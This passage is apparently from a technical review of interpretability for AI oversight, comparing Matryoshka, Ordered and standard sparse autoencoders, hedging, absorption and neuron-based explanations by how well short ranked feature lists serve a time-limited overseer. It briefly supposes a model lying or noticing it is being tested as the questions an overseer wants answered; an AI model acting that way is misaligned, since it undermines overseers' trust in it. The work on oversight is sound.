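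Early features become general because they appear in more terms of the loss. The first 2,048 features affect all five errors, and the last 34,816 affect only one. An early feature for punctuation marks lowers five errors on every comma, period and question mark, while an early feature for commas would lower them only on commas. The loss also discourages absorption. In an ordinary SAE, the "punctuation" feature can stay inactive on commas once a "comma" feature exists, which reduces the number of active features by one. In a Matryoshka SAE, the shortest part has no "comma" feature, so leaving "punctuation" inactive on commas would raise that part's error.

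Bussmann and colleagues saw this effect in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue" but still had a general feature that fired on female words without such exceptions.

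The dictionaries in the main experiment were trained on 500 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Absorption and splitting were measured with features for the first letter of a word. The table compares the full dictionaries at 40 active features per token.

| | Matryoshka SAE | Standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

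Nesting leaves 30% of the variance unexplained instead of 28%, which increases the error by about 7%. Feeding the reconstructions back into the language model hurt its predictions about as much with Matryoshka SAEs as with standard ones when larger numbers of features were active. Matryoshka SAEs were better at isolating single concepts, and most of their scores improved or held steady as the dictionary grew, whereas other designs often got worse. Training took about 50% longer. On a model trained to play chess, however, Matryoshka SAEs recovered known features of the board no better than other designs, and slightly worse when many features were active.

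### What the shorter parts lose

These results come from the whole dictionary, so they show the disadvantage of nesting only for someone who reads to the end. To measure the disadvantage for someone who stops early, Bussmann and colleagues trained a second Matryoshka SAE with nested parts of 2,304, 4,608, 9,216, 18,432 and 36,864 features. They also trained five separate SAEs of the same sizes, each with the same average number of active features as the matching part.

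The separate SAEs explained more of the variance than the nested one. The nested SAE's reconstructions also harmed the model's predictions more, but this difference shrank as the researchers added parts. By that second measure, nesting does the most harm to people who read only the shortest part, and they are the readers an ordered explanation is supposed to help.

On an average token, 32 features are active in the full dictionary, and 22 of them are among the first 2,304, which make up its shortest part. Someone who has learned only that part, 6% of the dictionary, can therefore recognise 69% of the features active on a typical token.

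Adding stopping points increases the harm to the model's predictions. In a shorter training run, Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries with three, five and ten nested parts. The three-part dictionary did less harm than the five-part one but had more absorption. The ten-part dictionary, whose smallest part had 384 features, had slightly less absorption than the five-part one, but it did clearly more harm and its features were harder to interpret.

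They also tried a version in which the later parts could not influence how the earlier ones trained, which comes close to writing the best short dictionary first and then extending it. Absorption fell when few features were active, but the model's predictions suffered more and the features were worse at identifying concepts. The best short description was apparently not the best start for a long one, as with Equitz and Cover's single number.

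### Budgets counted in active features

For an overseer who examines one token at a time, the budget is the number of active features they can read on that token. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, trained a sparse autoencoder for such readers. It ranks each token's active features by strength, and its loss averages the reconstruction error from keeping only the strongest feature, the strongest two, and so on up to the strongest 128.

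Researchers trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE), with 65,536 features, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B so that its list of active features could be cut short at different points. It matched or beat ordinary SAEs trained separately for budgets of 32, 64 and 128 active features. An automated test rated its features almost as interpretable at 128 as at 32, while ordinary SAEs became less interpretable with more active features. Ordinary SAEs trained for 128 features performed poorly when cut to fewer, so training for early stopping mattered. Training on every eighth stopping point worked as well as training on all of them, but training on every 64th was significantly worse at budgets below 128.

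This experiment is the best evidence for the view. A separate SAE trained only for 32 features could in principle have learned the same dictionary as the nested SAE, so the nested SAE cannot beat the best possible SAE for that budget. Where the nested SAE did better, the separate one must have fallen short of its optimum. The experiment therefore shows that nesting hurts performance less than ordinary imperfections in training do, which may be all a practitioner needs to know. It covers only one model. The order of the features also changes from token to token, so it does not give an overseer a single ranked list for the whole model.

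### A strict order over single features

A Matryoshka SAE with five parts does not order the features within each part. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) made every feature a stopping point. Their Ordered SAE uses the nested dropout loss described above but allows only the m strongest features to be active on each token.

They state a theorem under which this training recovers the true features in the right order. It assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most m true features with positive strengths. It also assumes that any 2m of the true feature directions are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), so each activation has only one such description. Under these assumptions, any dictionary with the lowest possible loss contains exactly the true features, ordered from most to least frequent.

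The proof assumes the frequency order rather than deriving it from the loss. It first argues that the best dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly, and then that this dictionary must contain the true features in some order. Finally, it rules out every order except frequency order because the theorem has assumed that the features are sorted by frequency, without comparing the losses of different orders.

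Putting a rarer feature before a more common one can reduce a reader's error. Suppose two features are at right angles and never occur together. One fires on 10% of tokens with strength 1, and the other fires on 5% with strength 3. A reader who stops after one feature has an average squared error of 0.45 if the more common feature comes first, and 0.10 if the rarer one does. This is because omitting a feature adds its frequency multiplied by its squared strength to the error.

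The first step of the proof can fail as well. Suppose two features point in directions 20 degrees apart, and each fires with strength 1 on half of the tokens, never together. If the explanation lists the two true features, the error is 0.5 for someone who reads one and zero for someone who reads both, which averages 0.25 if the two lengths count equally. A single feature halfway between them leaves an error of 0.03 at both lengths. This blend has a lower loss although it matches neither concept, and the same is true for any such pair less than 60 degrees apart. Researchers call a related effect hedging, in which a dictionary with too few features mixes several concepts into one. PCA avoids the problem because one solution is best at every length. Sparse features have no such guarantee, so minimizing the loss may reduce accuracy at one length to improve it at another.

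Ordered SAEs did well on artificial data with 100 known features in 80 dimensions, where five features were active in each sample. The table shows two scores. The first is how closely the learned features matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The second is how well their order agreed with the true order, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation.

| | Match with true features | Agreement with true order | Reconstruction error |
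|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered SAE | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.007 |
| Matryoshka SAE, fixed parts | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka SAE, random parts | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Standard SAE | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.026 |

This result was easier to get on these data because every feature had the same distribution of strengths, so sorting by frequency gave the same order as sorting by contribution to the error. Wang, Quach and colleagues were surprised that the most constrained SAE had the lowest error, which again suggests that the others had not reached their optimum. In a second artificial test, with 32 features, agreement with the true order was about 0.5 at best, and the Ordered SAE had a higher error than the standard one.

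Real models have no known true order of features, so the researchers trained several SAEs from different random starting points and compared them. On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 features, the order in pairs of Ordered SAEs agreed at almost 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for Matryoshka SAEs with fixed parts. But across the whole dictionary, the features themselves matched less well than those of Matryoshka SAEs. Ordered SAEs had more repeatable features at the top of the list than Matryoshka SAEs with random parts, but lost that advantage somewhere between the 1,024th and the 2,048th feature, and at around the 128th on the much smaller model Pythia-70M. That is a reasonable trade for an overseer who reads only the top of a list. Reconstruction was slightly worse too, although the researchers had tried few training settings.

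### Later tests of Matryoshka SAEs

Google DeepMind has since adopted the method. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, use a Matryoshka loss. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies the idea to image classifiers that base their predictions on concepts named by people. It orders the concepts before training, then trains a separate classifier on each prefix of that order, so one model can use a short or long list of concepts.

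A good order should also put the same features at the top each time researchers repeat the training. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for features that stay at the top, ranking them by influence on the model's predictions instead of reconstruction error. They began with a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma-2-2B and estimated how much each feature in its shortest part affected the model's next-token loss. They kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total effect, fixed the directions those features respond to, reset everything else and trained again. After seven rounds, 197 features, or 0.3% of the dictionary, were in both of the last two selections.

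These 197 features were useful. When the researchers trained a new SAE around them, it kept using them, whereas an SAE given 197 random directions instead gradually stopped using those. New SAEs built on the 197 features had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and did better on RAVEL, which tests whether features can separate one attribute of a thing from its others. But the new SAEs' automated interpretability scores dropped sharply when few features were active.

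The top of the list was more stable across retraining when more features were active per token. Many of the selected features reappeared in later rounds with 160 or 320 active features, but few did with 20 to 80, which is closer to the number a person could read. The core of 197 comes from runs with 320 active features per token, far more than a person could read.

### A precedent in ranked inputs

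Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, searched for a single order that would serve every budget when explaining which pixels of an image matter to a classifier. For each budget k, they kept the top k pixels, replaced the others with random values and measured the distortion as the squared change in the classifier's output. They sought the order with the lowest average distortion across all values of k.

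They also optimised separate sets of pixels for particular values of k. On images of handwritten digits, each set did well at its own budget and worse at others. Averaging the separate sets into one ranking came close to the best result at every budget, and optimising a single order directly did best overall. The larger sets mostly kept the pixels in the smaller ones and added more. In a photograph of a monkey, the first pixels covered parts of the face and body, and larger budgets added more of the body and the tail.

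Here the best explanations at different budgets were almost nested, even though nothing required them to be. But pixels are an easier case than features. Every budget uses the same 784 pixels of a digit and only their order can change, whereas an SAE trained for a different budget may learn different features altogether.

### Whether each prefix is the best of its length

A small average loss does not show that every prefix is close to the best explanation of its length. If a dictionary has five equally weighted parts, an average loss of 2% could mean a loss of 10% in one part and none in the other four. Bussmann and colleagues' comparison with separate SAEs suggests that the loss falls mainly on the shortest part.

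A defender can answer that developers choose how much weight each length gets in training and could give more to the lengths that overseers will read. Bussmann and colleagues tried the opposite, giving half of the total weight to the full dictionary. In that run, the nested SAE harmed the model's predictions about as little as a standard one, but absorption increased. Changing the weights shifts the disadvantage from some readers to others. It also requires developers to guess where overseers will stop reading, which a ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

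The more serious difficulty is that the tested prefixes are too long. At one minute per label, reading the labels for the 2,048 features in the shortest part of the main Matryoshka SAE would take 34 hours. An overseer with time for 100 labels would stop well inside that part, and the loss does not order the features within it. Wang, Quach and colleagues saw the consequence in their runs on Gemma-2-2B, where the shortest part of the fixed Matryoshka SAEs had 128 features. Agreement on the order of those features was close to zero across random starts.

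Balagansky and colleagues have shown that a single SAE can compete with separate ones at 32, 64 and 128 active features per token, which is the relevant test for someone reading the features on one token. A comparable test for someone who wants to judge the whole model from a short list would compare the first 10 or 100 features of a single dictionary with dictionaries trained at those sizes, but Bussmann and colleagues' comparison starts at 2,304 features.

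## The case that short and long explanations need different features

The second view predicts that nesting most harms explanations of ten or a hundred features, which are far shorter than any that Bussmann and colleagues compared. When an explanation has room for only a few features, the best ones are summaries that each cover several things. A longer explanation is better if it lists those things separately, which makes the summaries redundant. But a ranked list can only be lengthened by adding features, so a summary at the top stays there. Leaving it out would harm readers who stop early, so no fixed order is best at every length.

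### A summary that a longer explanation drops

Suppose an overseer wants to predict a quantity y inside a model, where y is the sum of two independent causes, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1. The dictionary also contains a summary feature, x₃, which is y plus independent noise of variance 0.5. The table shows how much of y's variance the best linear prediction explains.

| Features read | Variance of y explained |
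|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ alone | 50% |
| x₃ alone | 80% |
| x₃ with x₁ or x₂ | 83% |
| x₁ and x₂ | 100% |

On its own, x₃ explains 80% of the variance in y, because its squared correlation with y is 2² / (2 × 2.5) = 0.8. Someone who already has x₁ needs only x₂, and can subtract x₁ from x₃ to get x₂ plus the noise. This difference explains 1/1.5, or two thirds, of the variance in x₂, so x₁ and x₃ together explain (1 + ⅔)/2 = 83% of the variance in y.

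A list that begins with x₃ is the best possible at one feature but 17 points short of the best at two. A list that begins with x₁ and x₂ is the best possible at two but 30 points short at one. If more than about 36% of overseers read only one feature and the rest read two, putting x₃ first gives a lower average error.

Equitz and Cover's theorem still holds here. If the causes and the noise follow bell curves, so does y, and a sender who can write any message can describe y in stages without loss. The Markov condition also holds between the two explanations, because x₁ and x₂ together contain everything that x₃ reveals about y. The two explanations conflict because a list can add only whole features. After x₃, an unrestricted sender would transmit just the part of y that x₃ left uncertain, but the dictionary has no feature for that part. The example is therefore an argument against ordering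 a fixed set of features, and does not show that the underlying information cannot be ordered.

### When picking the next best feature works

The usual way to build a ranking is to put the best single feature first, then the feature that adds most to it, and so on. This greedy method works well if features have diminishing returns, meaning that a feature never adds more to a long list than to a shorter list contained in it. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if this holds and adding a feature never makes a list worse, the first k features of a greedy ranking achieve at least 63% of the value of the best set of k features.

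The proof starts from the gap between the current list and the best set of k features. Adding that set to the list would close the gap. With diminishing returns, the separate gains from its k features add up to at least the full gap, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, no more than (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. The same list meets this guarantee at every k, so diminishing returns would guarantee ordered explanations a minimum quality at every budget.

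The example violates the condition. Adding x₁ to a list that contains only x₃ explains another 3% of the variance, but adding it to a list that contains x₃ and x₂ explains another 17%. Greedy ranking still reaches 83% with two features here, but it can do far worse in other cases. Suppose a model refuses a request when exactly one of two independent features is active, and each is active half the time. Neither feature alone helps predict refusals, so a greedy ranking would put both below any feature that helps even slightly, although the two together explain every refusal.

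When features are directions at right angles, the amount of reconstruction error each one removes doesn't depend on its place in the list, so sorting by that amount is optimal at every length. But an SAE has too many directions for all of them to be at right angles.

### How the sparsity penalty changes features

The example assumed a fixed dictionary, but SAE training also changes the features as the dictionary grows. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) attributes absorption to the sparsity penalty. In one of its examples, a feature for US cities does not activate on Detroit.

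Suppose "US city" applies to 25% of tokens and "Detroit" to a fifth of those. With one feature for each concept, an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 features are active per token. Training can lower this number by pointing the "Detroit" feature along the sum of both concepts and switching "US city" off whenever "Detroit" is active. The reconstruction is just as good, but an average of only 0.25 features are active per token. An overseer who reads only the general feature would conclude that a passage about Detroit mentions no US city.

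The pressure towards sparsity also produces combined features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe every coloured shape with six features, two of which are active at a time. A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. The nine features add no information, but they give a sparser description.

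The best dictionary for a small budget depends on what the budget limits. An overseer who can learn only six labels should learn the three colours and three shapes, which cover all nine combinations. An overseer who already knows the labels but can read only one feature per image should read "blue square", since "blue" omits the shape. Two overseers with small budgets may therefore need to see parts and combinations in different orders.

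*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting in the Gemma Scope dictionaries by testing how well a few features could identify a word's first letter. If a classifier did much better with two features than with one, the letter's feature had split. In one example, L showed this jump but N did not. Splitting and absorption were both more common in sparser SAEs, and absorption was also more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries.

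### What changes between dictionary sizes

If longer explanations only added features, a large SAE would contain a small SAE's features plus new ones. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features between SAEs of different sizes, a method they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and used two Gemma Scope SAEs.

They compared each feature in a larger SAE with its closest match in a smaller one, using the angle between their directions. Features without a close match usually improved the smaller SAE when added to it. For example, the 1,536-feature SAE had a feature for the phrase "make sure" that the 768-feature SAE lacked. The smaller SAE's error was 3.29 when that feature was active and 2.70 when it was not. The larger SAE had 657 features without a close match.

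Adding a feature from the larger SAE to the smaller one usually made the reconstruction worse if the smaller SAE already had a close match, because it then represented the same information twice. These features helped only when they replaced the smaller SAE's versions. Adding new features and swapping groups of matching ones turned an SAE with 768 features into one with 12,288 in four stages, and both kinds of change reduced the error on average. A larger dictionary therefore partly extends the smaller one and partly replaces it.

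This is the most direct evidence for the second view, but it comes from dictionaries that were not trained to be nested. It shows that separate training does not produce an ordered explanation, but it does not show how much accuracy a reader would lose if training required one. The stitched features also kept the strengths from their original SAEs, and further training might have reduced the damage from overlap.

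Leask and colleagues then asked whether specific features are built from general ones. They trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE, so that each direction became a sum of about four "meta-features" from a set of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's meta-features, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

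The meta-features closely resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. A reader could therefore learn the small dictionary first and use it to partly understand "Einstein", which supports a coarse-to-fine order. But the meta-features account for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they leave out much of what distinguishes specific features. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size suits every task and advise researchers to try several.

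### Narrow dictionaries blend concepts

Small dictionaries are more prone to hedging, Chanin and colleagues' term for the blending of related concepts. Hedging comes from squared error, while absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and gets worse as the dictionary grows.

In one of their toy models, the SAE has a single feature and there are two concepts at right angles. The general concept appears alone on 30% of tokens and together with the specific one on another 10%. If the feature points exactly along the general concept, the average squared error is 0.10. Turning it 17 degrees towards the specific concept reduces the error to 0.07, because the improvement on tokens with both concepts outweighs the loss on tokens with only the general one. If the two frequencies are swapped, the best feature is 40 degrees from the general concept, almost halfway between the two, and turning the feature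 that far reduces the error from 0.30 to 0.05.

A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this blending, because the specific concept never appears without the general one and the blended feature fires no more often than a pure one would. When the concepts were independent, the SAE learned one of them correctly, and the constant b in its reconstruction included the average contribution of the other.

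To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training. They then checked how much further the original features had moved along the new features' directions than along random ones. Without hedging, there would be no extra movement. On Gemma-2-2B, the effect was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

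They also added one feature to an SAE with 8,192 features. The new feature responded to style sheets in web pages. The existing feature that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets. Its old direction had apparently contained some of the new concept. If so, adding one more feature changes the best version of a feature the reader already knows, and a list that keeps the old version also keeps its error.

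This matters for nested SAEs because each short prefix has to work as a narrow SAE. Chanin and colleagues found that Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging, most of all in the shortest prefixes.

Hedging makes a general feature respond more strongly when a specific concept is present, while absorption makes it respond less. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two distortions by changing the weight of each prefix in the training loss. In a toy model with one general concept and three specific ones, giving the prefix a quarter of the full dictionary's weight recovered the concepts almost perfectly.

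On Gemma-2-2B, they trained dictionaries with five nested parts, from 128 to 32,768 features. The features scored best on several measures when training gave each part about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one, so that the smallest part had 32% of the full dictionary's weight. But no single set of weights can remove both distortions for every concept, because the right balance depends on how often the concepts occur together.

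### The price of features with one meaning

A blended feature may be the most accurate choice for someone who reads only one, but it is harder to understand. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello added this cost to the rate-distortion account of SAEs. They define polysemanticity as

P = average over features of (1 − c²),

where c is the cosine of the angle between a feature and the true concept it matches best. P is zero if every feature stands for one concept and 0.5 if every feature is an equal blend of two. The feature that turned by 17 degrees above has a P of about 0.08.

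The rate-distortion-polysemanticity function R*(D₀, P₀) is the smallest average number of active features an SAE needs to keep its error at or below D₀ and its polysemanticity at or below P₀. Lowering P₀ leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, so it can never reduce this number. This part of the result needs no assumptions about the model, but it does not show how much the number rises, if at all.

To calculate the cost, Mencattini and colleagues use a simplified world. Concepts are directions of length one at right angles, and each is either fully present or absent. The SAE has no constant terms, and every feature is a sum of whole concepts. For a monosemantic SAE that never reports a concept that is absent, they prove that

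D + R = the average number of concepts present.

Each concept present in a token either uses one active feature or adds one unit of squared error. If tokens have three concepts on average and the explanation reports an average of two, the average squared error is one.

Suppose that "red" and "triangle" always appear together, on half of all tokens. A blended feature describes them perfectly with an average of 0.5 active features per token. A monosemantic explanation needs twice as many to reach the same error, because the average number of concepts present is 1. In general, let δ be the largest error that a monosemantic SAE can have while still matching the best blended SAE with a budget of k. The monosemantic SAE's average number of active features must then be at least the average number of concepts minus δ, which is always more than k.

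The law also implies that, in this simplified world, the best monosemantic dictionary of m features contains the m most common concepts, and the best one of m + 1 features adds the next most common. Monosemantic dictionaries can therefore be nested, with each still the best monosemantic dictionary of its size. Short and long explanations conflict only when features can blend concepts. Under these assumptions, an overseer who insists on one meaning per feature can use a single order for every dictionary size, but gets a less accurate short explanation than blends would allow.

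Mencattini and colleagues argue, contrary to Chanin and colleagues, that blending depends on how often concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated. In a world with three concepts and an SAE with two features, merging two concepts is better than leaving one out if the second appears more often with the first than without it. Two independent concepts that each appear on 60% of tokens meet this condition, since they appear together on 36% and the second appears alone on 24%. They probably disagree in part because Chanin and colleagues' SAE has a constant term that can account for an independent concept's average, while Mencattini and colleagues' model has none.

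In a real language model, the true concepts are unknown, so researchers rely on indirect measures of interpretability. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine common measures and found that none clearly improved as SAEs were allowed more active features and more error, although their theory predicts improvement. Automated interpretability scores, which rely on a language model's judgement, moved opposite to the prediction in 89% of comparisons for one type of SAE on Gemma. This weakens the evidence from such scores that nested SAEs remain interpretable at several budgets. The test is not conclusive, because the theorem concerns the most monosemantic SAE possible at each budget, and these SAEs were not trained to be monosemantic.

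### Finding the best short explanation

Writing a separate explanation for each budget would avoid the ordering problem, but it would require finding the best explanation of each length. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, showed how hard this can be. They call a set of a classifier's inputs, such as pixels in an image, relevant if holding them fixed and randomising the rest leaves the classifier's decision unchanged with at least a chosen probability.

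For classifiers with yes-or-no inputs, deciding whether a relevant set of at most k inputs exists is NP^PP-complete, and computer scientists believe NP^PP problems to be considerably harder than those in NP. Approximating the smallest set is also hard in the worst case. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of inputs and α is any number between 0 and 1. Listing all d inputs is at most d times longer than necessary, so for large d the best possible guarantee is hardly better than listing everything.

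The proof turns a hard logic puzzle into a classifier that can answer "yes" in two ways. If the puzzle has a solution, fixing a small set of inputs makes "yes" very likely. If it has no solution, making "yes" very likely requires fixing almost all of a long block of inputs, because the classifier also answers "yes" when the whole block is on. A method that could find a set even roughly close to the smallest would therefore reveal whether the puzzle has a solution.

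Greedy ranking does not avoid this problem. In the long block, each input that someone fixes doubles the chance that the rest of the block is on, so returns increase instead of diminishing. The theorem concerns specially constructed classifiers and their inputs, and a real model's features may be easier to search. But it applies equally to separate and ordered explanations. Without extra structure, an overseer cannot expect proof that a ten-feature explanation of either kind is close to the best of its length.

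### Refinement that removes items

In one method with formal guarantees, refinement makes an explanation shorter. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, look for a set of pixels that guarantees an image classifier's decision however the other pixels change within a set range. Because checking this on a large network is slow, they merge neurons that behave alike into a smaller, abstract network whose output ranges contain the original network's outputs.

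If a set of pixels guarantees the decision in the abstract network, it also does so in the original. But the wide ranges make the test too strict, so the first explanation contains more pixels than necessary. The method then splits some of the merged neurons, which narrows the ranges and lets it drop more pixels. It ends with a set from which no single pixel can be removed, although a different set may be smaller.

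With a 100-second limit on images of handwritten digits, explanations averaged 507 pixels using an abstract network with 10% of the neurons and 286 pixels using one with 50%. They averaged 409 pixels using the original network directly and 204 pixels using the full method, which refines as it goes.

Each refined explanation is a subset of the one before it, so the coarsest is the longest. Each refinement takes more computing time and leaves less to read. An overseer who stops the computation early therefore has a valid explanation that is too long to read. Bassan and colleagues have shown that a coarse view can come with a guarantee about the full model, but an overseer with limited attention needs the short explanation first and the longer ones later.

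### Neurons as fixed units

Splitting, absorption and hedging all depend on a dictionary trained at a chosen size, but the model's own neurons do not change with the overseer's budget. A neuron here is a unit inside a layer that computes a strength and adds a fixed direction, scaled by that strength, to the activation, so it contributes in the same way as an SAE feature. Researchers mostly turned away from neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things.

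In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that this was a mistake. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job. Many apparent mixtures had grown from a single idea. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

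Anthropic's researchers reached a similar conclusion by looking at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fired on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and on another about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The prompts look unrelated, but the neuron added the name "John" in both cases. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

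If neurons are this readable, two overseers with different budgets can at least discuss the same objects, and a label learned from a short list keeps its meaning in a longer one. That would remove the problems Leask and colleagues found between dictionary sizes, as well as the hedging caused by the choice of dictionary size.

The number of neurons to read is still large. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) reports that their test kept the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons in each layer on each token, which raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. This is a small share of the network's neurons, but still a lot for a person to read. Allowing the same increase in loss on 23 models, inneratom-ai found that larger models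 need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, while the number per token rose about twentyfold.

Neurons also represent things at whatever level of detail the model uses. Cammarata trained image classifiers across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller ones had general neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for specific cars. A small classifier's neurons would make a convenient short explanation of a large one. But unlike Bassan and colleagues' abstract networks, the small classifier is trained separately, so an explanation of it isn't guaranteed to hold for the large one.

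Fixing the units does not determine which of them to read first. In the opening example, x₁, x₂ and x₃ keep the same meanings throughout, yet the best single feature is not in the best pair. The same could happen with neurons if one roughly summarizes what several others compute. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of them for concepts related to the fact. When many neurons contribute in this way, a neuron's value to a reader depends on which others the reader has already seen.

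## The case that the order must follow the overseer's question

Even if every feature had a fixed meaning, someone would still have to decide what the first few lines of an explanation are for. Most of the orders described so far are based on reconstruction error, so a feature's place depends on how much of the activation it accounts for. On the third view, this is the wrong standard, because an overseer wants to know whether the model is lying, or whether it has noticed that a conversation is a test, and has no use for a rebuilt activation. An order that is optimal for one measure of error is generally not optimal for another, so the best order for reconstruction may not answer the overseer's question until late in the list.

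The proofs behind this view concern compressed data and images. Applying them to a language model's internals is an inference.

### An optimal order that ignores the question

Gong and Gong prove in *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision* that a description can be the best possible at every length while its first half contains no information about the answer to a simple question. Their source has two independent, normally distributed parts, A and B. A varies much more than B (say, with variances of 100 and 1), and the question is whether B is positive.

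The best way to describe such a pair under squared error is reverse water-filling, the rule that Babaoglu and colleagues' proof also relies on. A small fraction of a bit removes the same share of the error in whichever part it describes, so it does the most good where the most error remains. At the start that is A, and it stays A until A's error has fallen from 100 to 1, which takes

½ log₂(100/1) = 3.32 bits.

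From then on the two errors are equal, and the sender splits any further bits evenly between A and B. The table shows what a reader knows at several stopping points.

| Bits read | Error left in A | Error left in B | Variance explained | Chance of guessing B's sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 1.66 | 10 | 1 | 89% | 50% |
| 3.32 | 1 | 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 5.32 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 99.5% | 83% |
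| 7.32 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 99.9% | 92% |

A reader who stops at 3.32 bits has 98% of the variance but can answer the question no better than chance. A sender who knew the question could have answered it with one bit.

This source is an ideal case for ordered descriptions, since a Gaussian source can be refined in stages without loss and every prefix here is optimal for reconstruction. The problem comes entirely from the choice of error measure. The proof requires only that the answer to the overseer's question depends on low-variance directions. Gong and Gong give the example of photographs, where lighting and broad areas of colour vary most but captions seldom mention either.

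### Whether models hide important things in small directions

A network can rely heavily on a direction that varies little. In an example from *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a small network learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about the same input, one whose answer was a simple linear function of the input and one whose answer was a complicated function. The network got both right on every test example, and its final step handled both the same way. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy answer accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The first few principal components clearly separated the inputs by the easy answer but hardly at all by the hard one.

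Part of the gap arises because networks tend to learn easy things first. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard question first. A complicated function can also take several forms inside a network, which spreads its variance over more directions. The researchers saw similar gaps between common and rare features, and in other kinds of network, including transformers, the kind used for language models.

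The experiments come from an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). The paper infers from them that training autoencoders on squared error favours high-variance features and may neglect others that are important to the computation. This is the closest evidence to the example with A and B, but it comes from small networks and artificial tasks.

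Steering experiments do not remove the problem. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to intervene on from an analysis that already favours high-variance features. The experiments can then confirm that a feature matters without showing what the analysis missed. Ignoring variance would not help either. In the small network, only two dimensions of the layer affect the output, so a ranking that treated every direction alike would consist mostly of noise. An overseer needs some other standard of importance, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest starting from the model's behaviour.

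### What it costs to answer first

Suppose the sender reverses the order and begins with the answer, T. Gong and Gong define the price of doing this as the extra rate needed to give both the answer and a reconstruction with error D, compared with the reconstruction alone:

π(D) = min I(X; T, X̂) − R(D),

where the minimum covers all reconstructions X̂ with an average error of at most D. They prove that

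max(0, H(T) − R(D)) ≤ π(D) ≤ H(T | X̂\*).

Here H(T) is the number of bits it takes to state the answer, and H(T | X̂\*) is the uncertainty that remains about the answer given an optimal reconstruction, X̂\*. The lower limit holds because a description that contains the answer cannot be shorter than the answer. The upper limit comes from taking an optimal reconstruction and adding whatever information about the answer it lacks. No extra bits are needed exactly when some optimal reconstruction already determines the answer.

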